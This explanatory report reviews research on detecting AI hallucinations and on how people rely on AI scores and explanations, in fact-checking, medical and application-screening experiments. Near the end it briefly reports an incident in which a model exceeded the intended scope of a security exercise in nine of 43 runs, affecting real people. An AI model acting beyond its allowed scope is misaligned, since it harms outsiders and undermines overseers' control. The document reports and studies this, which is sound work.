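If six of ten answers give G12C in various wordings and four give G12D, the semantic entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and about 2.3 if they all meant something different. A cruder measure that compared only the wording could reach 2.3 for ten differently worded answers that all meant G12C.

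Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But performance depends heavily on the material. On the benchmark used in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone reached 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825.

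Semantic entropy misses any error the model makes every time, such as a common misconception in its training data. Ten identical answers score 0 whether they are right or wrong. Semantic entropy can also raise false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1 October 1998" and sometimes as "1998", the software treated these as different answers.

Generating repeated answers also takes a lot of computation. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that uses a model's internal states during a single answer to predict the result of repeated sampling, 10 to 20 times faster. It scores each phrase separately. In their example, a sentence dates Marie Curie's Nobel Prize to 1901 instead of 1903. The sentence as a whole gets a middling score of 0.52, but the date stands out with a phrase score of 0.81. Because the add-on learns from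 repeated answers, it probably misses consistent errors, as repeated sampling does.

A source-support check might compare a chatbot's summary of a lease with the lease itself. *HalluScan* (2026) explains that these checks use models trained to decide whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They also work on errors the chatbot makes consistently, because they do not rely on how often it repeats a claim. But they pass a false statement if the source contains the same mistake, and they may flag a true statement that the source leaves out. They can also approve every sentence of a summary that omits the clause the tenant most needed.

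The remaining option is to ask a model whether the statement is true. This requires neither repeated answers nor a source, but the model misses errors in subjects its training covered poorly and errors it would have made itself. Early judges did poorly. *MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on answers to health questions, most of which were deliberately wrong answers generated by GPT-3.5. On a 0-to-1 measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, GPT-4 scored 0.56, laypeople 0.57 and people with medical training 0.70. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer judges do much better.

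### Inflated test results

To test a detector, researchers must first know which answers were wrong. Many have used ROUGE to decide this, which measures how many words an answer and a reference answer share in the same order. If the score is below 0.3, they count the answer as a hallucination.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *The Illusion of Progress*, a paper at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. Three people graded each of 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE and a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. Both caught about 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge.

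The researchers then retested six detectors on two small open models, using the model judge as the standard. The biggest drop was for perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own wording was. On one set of search questions, its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, which is not much better than guessing. The paper reports this as a fall of 45.9%, but that is the drop as a share of the lower number. As a share of the original number, it is 31%. Semantic entropy held up better, falling from 0.836 to 0.729 on the same questions, and a few detectors improved on some question sets.

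Much of the inflation came from answer length. A long answer overlaps less with a short reference, so ROUGE tends to score it as wrong. Any detector that flags long answers then looks accurate. When the researchers repeated sentences within the answers without changing any facts, one measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. Wrong answers tend to be longer even by the better standard. For one model, the average length of several answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. An organisation choosing a detector should therefore ask how the vendor decided which test answers were wrong, and whether the detector beats a word count.

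### A fact-checking experiment

The most thorough test of how people use such scores is in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026). In the first stage, 1,501 people from a broadly representative US sample each judged 30 statements, making 45,030 decisions. In the second stage, new participants each judged 40 statements, making another 80,000 decisions.

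The statements came from a database of short claims that some people had written from Wikipedia and others had labelled, and 65.4% of them were true. For each statement, participants saw the tool's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They could use any outside source before entering their own estimate. They then learned the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each correct decision, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

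The tool was a model judge, GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probability it gave each word. They calibrated these scores by sorting the statements into 200 bands and replacing each score with the share of statements in its band that were true. About 80% of statements with a calibrated score of 0.8 are therefore true. Participants had to answer questions to show they understood this.

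Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the probability that a person who sees the score x decides correctly. They compare V(x) with max(x, 1 − x), the accuracy of following the score alone. If the score is 0.8, answering "true" is right 80% of the time, and if it is 0.3, answering "false" is right 70% of the time. Someone who combined the score sensibly with their own knowledge would never do worse than max(x, 1 − x) on average, because they could always follow the score.

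Participants did do worse when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. Between those values they did better than the score. At 0.5, where following it is no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. The first-stage estimates at three scores show when to automate a decision and when to refer it to a person:

| Score x | Accuracy of following the score | Accuracy of a person who sees it, V(x) | Better choice |
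|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% (answer "false") | 73% | Automate |
| 0.57 | 57% (answer "true") | 64% | Refer to a person |
| 0.81 | 81% (answer "true") | 79% | Automate |

If there were 100 statements at each score, people who saw the scores would judge 216 of the 300 correctly. Always following the scores would give 214 correct judgments, and automating the first and last groups while referring the middle group to people would give 221.

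This rule treats all mistakes as equally bad. It would automatically label a statement with a score of 0.70 as true, even though three in ten such statements are false, because a person would do no better on average. If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, the limits have to change. The method allows this because V can measure something other than accuracy.

In the second stage, the researchers tested five arrangements. The table also includes the accuracy of the tool on its own:

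| Who decides | What people see | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No individual scores | 68.9% |
| People decide everything | The exact score | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three score levels | 72.5% |
| The tool decides everything | – | 73.3% |
| The tool decides confident cases, people the rest | No individual scores | 74.7% |
| The tool decides confident cases, people the rest | The exact score | 74.9% |

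Here "confident" means a score close to 0 or 1. When people made every decision, seeing the score raised their accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, but they were still slightly less accurate than the tool alone. Automating the confident cases added another 2.6 points. Once those cases were automated, showing people the score on the rest added only 0.2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

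This is because the informative scores are near 0 or 1, and the tool has already decided those cases. The remaining scores, roughly between one-third and two-thirds, should hardly change anyone's mind. A better way of combining people's answers with the tool's scores would not have helped much either. The researchers calculated that the best possible combination was right 75.3% of the time.

### Less effort but too little trust

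Participants put in less effort when the tool was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements with a score of 1 than on those with a score of 0.5. This looks like over-reliance, but they also gave the score too little weight when making decisions on the same confident cases, which is under-reliance.

Spending less time on these cases is reasonable, since research adds little when the score is almost certainly right. But people who skip the research should follow the score, and participants too often followed their own opinion instead. The reduced effort did little damage by itself. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing scores made people's own information 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer overall, and 2.7 points less likely for statements with scores below 0.25.

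People could give a score too little weight because they think too little of the tool or too much of their own judgement. To separate the two, the researchers first estimated how much people's judgements revealed about the truth when they saw no individual scores. They then examined how people who did see scores combined them with their own evidence. A simple version of the model uses log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(p / (1 − p)):

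log-odds(answer) = a × log-odds(own evidence) + b × log-odds(score)

If the two kinds of evidence are independent, and true and false statements are equally common, both weights should be 1. Participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the score a weight of 0.8. Suppose a person's own evidence puts the chance that a statement is true at 30%, and the score is 75%. With both weights at 1, the combined chance is 56%, so the person should answer "true". With the participants' weights, it is 38%, so the person answers "false".

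The fuller analysis supports the same conclusion. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas correcting their slight neglect of the tool would raise it by only 0.1 points. Their answers also show this overconfidence directly, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true. They remained overconfident even though they learned the right answer after every statement.

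The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes everyone combines evidence in the same way. Its results may not apply to professionals, since an earlier study found nearly the reverse among radiologists, who gave a weight of 0.87 to their own evidence and 0.26 to the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. If so, showing reviewers the tool's track record would help radiologists more than it would have helped these participants.

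### What changes with a better model

The 2026 revision repeats the calculation with scores from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model with access to web search. It classified 86.4% of the statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. Under the best policy, the share of statements referred to people drops from 45.5% to 13.9%. The gain from involving people drops from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

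If people saw Sol's scores but still made every decision, their predicted accuracy would be 83.0%, 3.4 points lower than Sol's own. Human review of every item would therefore add more mistakes than it removed. The prediction is based on V(x) from 2024, and people might give more weight to the scores of a tool they knew to be better.

Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent mistakes and found that the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is typical, Sol's real error rate on these statements is closer to 5% than 14%.

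### Verdicts without a track record

An earlier experiment found that an AI's verdicts could make people's judgements worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (PNAS, 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. It called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. But it confirmed only three of the true headlines, called four false and was unsure about 13.

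ChatGPT's verdicts did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. The gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones they believed narrowed by 4.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Fact checks written by people widened the gap by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed so few true headlines that it could hardly have had the same effect.

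Participants over-relied on ChatGPT when it called true headlines false, and their belief in those headlines fell by about 13 points. Their belief in the only two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points. This rise was more reasonable than it seems, because 13 of the 15 headlines with an "unsure" verdict were true. A calibrated score for "unsure" would have been about 0.87, but participants saw only the hedged wording and had to guess what it meant.

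### From doubt to a changed decision

To avoid being misled by a wrong answer, a person has to doubt it, check it, find the error and then change their decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research and finds that nearly all studies measure whether the answer influenced the decision, but few measure the earlier steps. So when a warning has no effect, it is often unclear whether people ignored it, never checked the answer, or checked and missed the error.

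In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024), a warning that AI responses might be inaccurate made people slightly better at telling correct answers from invented ones. In the study, 419 people rated the accuracy of AI answers from 1 to 5. Some answers were correct, and others contained minor or major inventions. The warning lowered the average rating of answers with major inventions from 2.56 to 2.30, and of those with minor ones from 3.29 to 3.13. Ratings of correct answers stayed at about 4, almost unchanged, so the warning didn't just make people more suspicious of everything. However, participants only had to rate the answers, not act on them.

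General warnings have less effect when people have to use an answer. Of the measures Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, these warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as much when a notice told them it could make mistakes. Telling people where a system tends to fail seems to work better, and did so in three kinds of task. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier.

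*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether highlighting doubtful passages helps people decide what to check. In the study, 192 people who did not work in medicine each answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that got four right and four wrong. One group saw improbable words shaded red, another saw a score for each step of the model's argument, a third saw one score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no scores. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

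Shading individual words increased agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and the researchers found no sign that the increase was limited to cases where the model was correct. One problem is that a word's probability is not a reliable guide to whether it is true. A model may assign a low probability to a correct word because the fact could be phrased equally well another way, or a high probability to a wrong date.

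Scores for each step reduced checking but did not increase agreement. People clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without scores, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They apparently treated the scores as a substitute for looking things up, although the scores came from the same model as the answers. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66% across the four groups.

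Some participants checked and still got answers wrong. One reported "carefully verifying information through web search" and felt very confident, but answered only half of the questions correctly. Participants were more confident in their own answers (4.2 out of 5 on average) than in the model's (3.4). They had good reason to be in this case, because the model was right only half the time.

Help with checking can be very effective while it lasts. Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, tested a tool that searches for evidence and earlier fact checks. They randomly assigned people to receive its verdict with sources, to explore the evidence with its guidance, or to read unrelated news. A fourth group, recruited later, checked claims on their own. There were 961 participants in all. Ten days later, those who returned judged new claims without the tool:

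| Group | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with sources | 84% | 61% |
| Guided exploration | 84% | 59% |
| Unrelated news | 59% | 61% |
| Own search | 73% | 77% |

Both groups that used the tool did far better than the news group at first, but they did no better on new claims once they had lost access to it. Even guided exploration, which was designed to teach people how to check claims, produced no measurable lasting skill. The result for people who searched on their own is less certain because the researchers did not randomly assign them along with the others. Only 46% of them returned, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, and those who returned may have been more capable or motivated.

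### From news claims to hallucinations

People are probably less careful with everyday AI answers than these experiments suggest, because the participants knew their job was to judge whether something was true. Someone who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund just wants the refund, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that people in conversation seldom assess truth unless something prompts them. The 192 users studied in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often checked answers that mattered to them professionally or personally, but typically accepted everyday ones without checking.

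Hallucinations can also be harder to spot than the false statements in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which were short and stood alone. An invented detail may sit in the middle of a long and otherwise correct answer. About 35% of the statements in the experiment were false, far more than most organisations would accept from a chatbot. When errors are rare, most calibrated scores will be close to 1, so the rule for automation would let nearly everything through without review.

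The scores may be less reliable on hallucinations than in the experiment, where GPT-4o scored statements that people had written. A model that scores its own statements may well miss its own mistakes, and a tool calibrated on human-written claims would then score those mistakes too high.

There is some evidence that people also underuse good AI answers outside fact-checking. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public who had help from leading models identified relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their usual resources.

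The limits of 0.33 and 0.69 apply to one group of people and one set of statements, but an organisation can measure its own V(x). It would sample its own model's statements, determine which are correct, calibrate the scores on them and record how accurately its reviewers decide at each score. If reviewers are less accurate than the score on high-scoring statements, requiring them to approve each one makes the results worse. The sample needs to include enough false statements with high scores, because automation would let those errors through.

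## Explanations attached to AI advice

In most experiments so far, explanations have made people more likely to follow AI advice without making them much better at noticing when it is wrong. Explanations are meant to give reviewers the reasons that a truth score leaves out, since someone who can see why a system recommended something has a chance to notice bad reasoning. Regulators also hope for this benefit. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output.

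Those experiments cover both feature attributions, which are calculations performed on a model, and written explanations, which are additional text generated by a language model.

### What a feature attribution accounts for

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the risk that a patient will be back in hospital within a month. The model has two inputs, the patient's age and the number of earlier admissions. For one patient, its estimates are:

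| What the model knows | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither input (the average patient) | 20% |
| Age only | 24% |
| Earlier admissions only | 44% |
| Both | 56% |

As in the earlier loan example, each input's Shapley share is the average of what it adds in each order. Age gets 8 points, because it adds 4 if it comes first and 12 if it comes after admissions. Admissions get 28 points, because they add 24 if they come first and 32 if they come after age. Whatever the model, the shares add up to the gap between the patient's estimate and the average, here 36 points, because the two steps cover the whole gap in either order. With more inputs, the method averages over every possible order. Twenty inputs have more than a million combinations, so software usually works from a sample. It also needs a rule for what "not knowing" an input means, and different rules can give different shares.

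The calculation does not include what happens to the patient. Suppose a clerk has merged this patient's record with that of someone with the same name, and the patient has never been in hospital before. The shares are still 8 and 28, and they still add up, so they correctly account for an output that is wrong.

The attribution could still help here. It points to earlier admissions as the main reason for the high estimate, and a nurse can ask the patient about those in a few seconds. A faulty rule inside the model is harder to catch. If the model gives earlier admissions twice the weight they deserve, the nurse will see that they account for a large share of the estimate and probably find that sensible.

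Clinicians seem to struggle with biased AI advice even when it is explained. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw a biased model's advice with explanations, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Explanations can also hide unfair treatment of a group, which matters in hiring and lending.

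### Why written reasons may not be the real ones

A language model writes both its advice and its reasons one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each according to probabilities that depend on the text so far. Reasons that come before the advice can influence it, because the model continues from them, but reasons that come after it only have to be a plausible continuation. Other things in the prompt or the training data can also influence both the advice and the reasons without appearing in either.

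In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues built a screening tool of the second kind. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about an application, then a short summary, then a percentage for how likely the application was to meet a criterion. The researchers warn that the reasoning is "not a trace of actual decision-making". The same application could get different reasons and a different percentage on another run. Finding out what influenced a model takes other methods, such as tools that read its internal activity.

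A written explanation is best read as an argument for the advice. The argument may be sound, and a reader can often check parts of it, but a model that writes well can also produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

### The experiment with medical students

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such arguments on 257 medical students in China who had reached their clinical years. Each student answered 15 exam questions, for a total of 3,855 decisions. Each question described a patient and offered five drugs, one of which was correct.

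The students first divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs according to how likely each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right on 73.4% of the questions in the test bank, and divided the points again. The students had averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help. Their pay depended on how closely their points matched the correct answers.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, and two saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for atorvastatin and 30% for fenofibrate. In each pair, one group also read a paragraph of medical reasoning. Accuracy in the results means the number of points on the right drug, not the share of questions answered correctly:

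| GPT-4o's advice | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (73% of decisions) | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 |
| Wrong (27% of decisions) | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 |

The net effect weights each change by how often it applies:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 4.6 − 1.3 = 3.3 points

The explanations helped overall. If both changes stayed the same, explanations would do net harm only with a model that was right less than about 44% of the time. This assumes that a point gained matters as much as a point lost. If a point lost to wrong advice mattered more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained from right advice, the explanations would do net harm even with this model.

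Explanations most hurt students who had initially ranked the right drug first and then received wrong advice. The share who ended with the right drug was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one. Explanations helped students who had started with a wrong drug and received right advice almost as much, raising the share who ended with the right drug from 74.6% to 88.4%. In both cases, the explanation strengthened the effect of the advice.

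### Why the explanations had this effect

Khanna and colleagues propose that students took a convincing explanation as a sign that the advice was right, although a language model can write equally convincing explanations for right and wrong advice. To see how this would work, suppose a student gives the recommended drug 30% and the other four 17.5% each. If the model is right 73% of the time and its mistakes fall evenly on the other four drugs (6.75% each), the student should raise the recommended drug to

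(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 82%

In the researchers' account, a persuasive explanation multiplies the weight the student gives the recommended drug (0.30 × 0.73). If it doubles that weight, the student becomes 90% confident in the drug instead, which would be the right level of confidence if the model were right 84% of the time.

The researchers reversed this calculation to estimate, from each change of mind, how accurate the student seemed to think the model was. With explanations, students behaved as if the model were 88.2% accurate when its advice was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. Without explanations, the figures were 83.9% and 75.8%, so students already relied on the model slightly too much. Explanations also raised students' average certainty after wrong advice from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale from 0.2 (points spread evenly) to 1 (all points on one drug).

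These results fit the proposed mechanism, but the model assumes that right and wrong advice came with equally persuasive explanations. Explanations also increased the size of students' changes of mind, and did so more after wrong advice than after right advice. The researchers interpret this as a loss of discernment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because right advice often agreed with what a student already thought, which left less to change.

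### Probabilities and selective explanation

An advice screen that gives a drug only 70% openly admits doubt, so it might seem to protect students from a persuasive paragraph. Khanna and colleagues conclude the opposite. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and by 3.1 points for those who saw a single answer. However, the difference between these two effects is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The accuracy levels also make probabilities look better than the changes do:

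| Format, when the advice was wrong | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Students who saw probabilities and an explanation still did slightly better than those who saw a single answer and no explanation. This may be partly because the second drug on the list was sometimes the right one. But when the advice was right, showing probabilities lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

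The paper mainly recommends selective explanation, which means giving reasons only when the model is confident or when the student is less able. It reports a gain of 4.4 points for the confidence rule and 4.7 for the ability rule, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything. But the 4.4 and 4.7 cover only the cases that receive an explanation, about half of the total. Averaged over all cases, each rule gains about 2.3 points, less than explaining everything. Even a perfect rule that explained only right advice would gain 4.6 points (0.73 × 6.3).

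Withholding explanations makes most sense for students who were accurate but unsure. Explanations raised their accuracy by 3.6 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 12.4 points when it was wrong, for a net loss of 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. Students who were often wrong but confident gained a net 9.9 points from explanations. An organisation that withheld explanations from everyone of above-average ability would also withhold them from able, confident students, who gained about 2 points.

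The paper values universal explanation at $1.82 billion a year and the ability-based rule at $2.59 billion. Both figures are extrapolated from students' exam answers to an assumed 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses worldwide, at an assumed $11,000 per error, and they use the overstated gains for selective rules. The arithmetic is also wrong, since 3.3% of 500 million diagnoses at $11,000 each comes to about $180 billion, not $1.82 billion.

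### Screening applications at MIT Solve

Lane and colleagues tested written explanations on real applications to MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social enterprises. MIT Solve receives thousands of applications a year, and its staff reject about half in a first screening. In the experiment, 228 evaluators (72 experts and 156 students and recent graduates) screened 48 applications to a 2024 competition on health equity.

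GPT-4 judged each application on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the applicant had at least a prototype. The other two called for judgement: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. The evaluators screened in two of three conditions, which were no AI advice, GPT-4's verdicts alone, and its verdicts with written reasons. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per application. The table gives the share of applications that evaluators passed:

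| GPT-4's verdict | No AI advice | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Fail on a judgement criterion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-4 was stricter than people, passing 20 of the 48 applications. Its advice made evaluators 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application. The increase was 6.5 points when they saw the verdict alone and 11.5 when they also saw reasons. The verdict accounted for most of the change in each row. Adding reasons made a significant difference only when GPT-4 failed an application on judgement, where it lowered the evaluators' pass rate by 11.5 points. The reasons influenced experts about as much as other evaluators.

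An evaluator can check a claim that there is no prototype by reading the application. A claim that the application is not good enough can't be checked in the same way, so a well-written argument has more influence. Mouse-click data provide some support for this. When GPT-4 gave factual reasons for failing an application, evaluators who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it. But they may have looked further because they already doubted the verdict.

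Rejecting more applications is an improvement only if the rejected ones are those that should not advance. In the 2024 version of the study, which used outside judges' ratings as the standard, evaluators given only verdicts selected better applications than those given verdicts with reasons or those working without AI. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analyze 3,002 decisions and report that both AI groups did better than evaluators working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version in which verdicts alone improved decisions but verdicts with reasons did not. The reasons also led evaluators to reject more applications that an expert panel thought should advance. The versions differ on whether explained advice is better than no advice, but none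 showed a benefit from adding reasons to the verdict.

### What MIT Solve put into use

MIT Solve went on to use AI in its screening without asking people to review every verdict. Its *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a tool that estimates each application's probability of passing and sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the applications marked "To Review". The arrangement that worked best in the fact-checking experiment was similar, with people judging only the statements the tool was unsure about.

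Staff then audited the tool's pass-or-fail decisions on 80 applications and agreed with 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that staff would have failed. Such mistakes add reading at the next stage but don't eliminate good applicants. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that staff passed. On a second look, staff decided that the tool had been right about one and that the other would not have reached the semifinals anyway.

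The audit is reassuring but small. If the 80 were a random sample, the true agreement rate could be from about 78% to 94%. MIT Solve also does not report how many of the 80 were fails, so readers cannot calculate how often the tool wrongly rejects an application, which is the more serious mistake.

Staff rejected most of the applications marked "To Review", from 59% in the economic prosperity competition to 73% in health. Only 3% of them became semifinalists, so MIT Solve suggests it could let the tool reject more of these applications automatically. That would save staff time but risk rejecting some applications that would have become semifinalists.

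The tool's reasons were worse than its verdicts. In 53% of the applications that both the tool and staff rejected, staff found at least one of the tool's reasons wrong. They judged 63% of its longer written rationales clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, and MIT Solve is not yet ready to send them. Such explanations could cause under-reliance. A reviewer who dismissed every verdict that came with a wrong reason would have dismissed more than half of these rejections, although staff agreed with all of them.

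### When explanations reduce over-reliance

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) give a reason for the disappointing results. People weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of being right, and many explanations hardly reduce that effort. For example, when someone must answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's reasons can take as much work as reading the passage, so it is tempting to accept the answer without checking.

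The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to choose the real exit from four options, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

In the first study, with 340 participants, the line made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance, and participants chose the right exit more often. Following a line and watching for a wall is much easier than solving a maze that big.

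In further studies, over-reliance fell more when the explanations were easier to check. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were meant to be harder to use than a line, because participants had to trace them on the maze themselves. Two other designs made mistakes stand out. One coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall, and the other showed only the route up to the wall, which prompts participants to ask how the AI got from there to the exit. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned more money, so participants could evidently check more carefully when it seemed worth the effort.

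Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier work that used other methods to force people to think before using an explanation, such as making them wait for it. People became less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept correct advice.

Explanations had an advantage in the mazes because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. Text can contain visible mistakes too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations contradicted themselves.

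### A condition that fits most of the results

An explanation seems to help people catch wrong advice when it lets them check the advice with less effort than doing the task themselves, and when wrong advice fails that check. The highlighted line met both requirements in the large mazes, but in the small ones it saved little effort and so made little difference.

The medical explanations did not meet them. In the example with atorvastatin and fenofibrate, the explanation listed the patient's cholesterol and triglyceride levels, which a student could confirm from the question. But the choice depended on which problem to treat first, and students were being tested on that judgment. Only a student who already knew the answer, and so did not need the explanation, could check that part. The overall gain of 3.3 points came from students following advice that was usually right.

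*Fool Me Once?* (2024) tests the second requirement more directly. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with AI advice, which came with written explanations, visual explanations, both or neither. The advice and the explanations could each be wrong. Explanations improved performance when correct advice had an accurate explanation and wrong advice had an inaccurate one. An accurate explanation attached to wrong advice misled people into agreeing with the advice. Written explanations led people to rely too much on the AI.

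The results from MIT Solve fit only partly. Reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's advice on matters of judgement, but not on factual criteria, which they could check. However, reasons did not clearly make evaluators more willing to overrule the AI's factual verdicts. With two and a half minutes per application, many may not have had time to use the reasons.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich and Dhooghe, 2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. It found no meaningful effect on accuracy compared with showing the AI's prediction alone. It also found evidence that written explanations increased reliance on the prediction, whether the prediction was right or wrong.

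SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of a model's mistakes when it gave an explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. However, the researchers revised their paper in August 2026 to say that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055). They also dropped their original claim of a "persuasion paradox" and concluded that no single kind of support works everywhere.

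Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that they raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16% (with a confidence interval from no effect to 33%), equivalent to 2 to 4 percentage points depending on the format. There was no measurable drop in how often people rightly overruled the AI. According to the paper, this does not show that people could tell right advice from wrong. As with the medical students, explanations may raise accuracy simply by persuading people to accept more good advice.

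Giving people something to check AI advice against is not enough, because they may read the explanation instead of checking. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users could compare the AI's advice with the shift plan on screen. Eye tracking showed that when the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. They liked having explanations, but accepted about as much advice as they did without them.

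### Decisions with no right answer

The condition cannot be met when the evidence supports more than one choice, since no check will show that the advice is wrong. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, studied 50 specialists in causal inference, the analysis of what causes what. Each analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. The researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour for four decisions in the analysis and for the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option.

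The specialists followed the agent on 86% of the decisions analysed, compared with 50% expected by chance. The trial compared agents that favoured opposite options, so it does not separate the effect of their arguments from the effect of their preferences. However, when the researchers asked the specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

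This is a problem for organisations that ask reviewers to justify their decisions in writing, because a good justification may show only that the reviewer has read the AI's explanation. Several evaluators at MIT Solve suggested forming their own opinion before seeing the advice. This would take more time, but it would leave a record of what they thought without the advice. It might not protect them from a persuasive explanation, however. The medical students all recorded their own estimates first, and the explanations still swayed them.

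## An AI laboratory's tools for reading its own models

The reasons a language model gives for its output may not be the real ones, so AI laboratories also build tools that examine the model's internal calculations. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which can carry information that never appears in the text.

Much of the recent work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company's researchers need such tools now because newer models do more of their work without writing it down, so their outputs and written reasoning show less of how they reach an answer. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The company also has misconduct to investigate.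 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Investigators want to know what led to those actions, and they may not be able to learn this from the transcript alone.

### Describing features automatically

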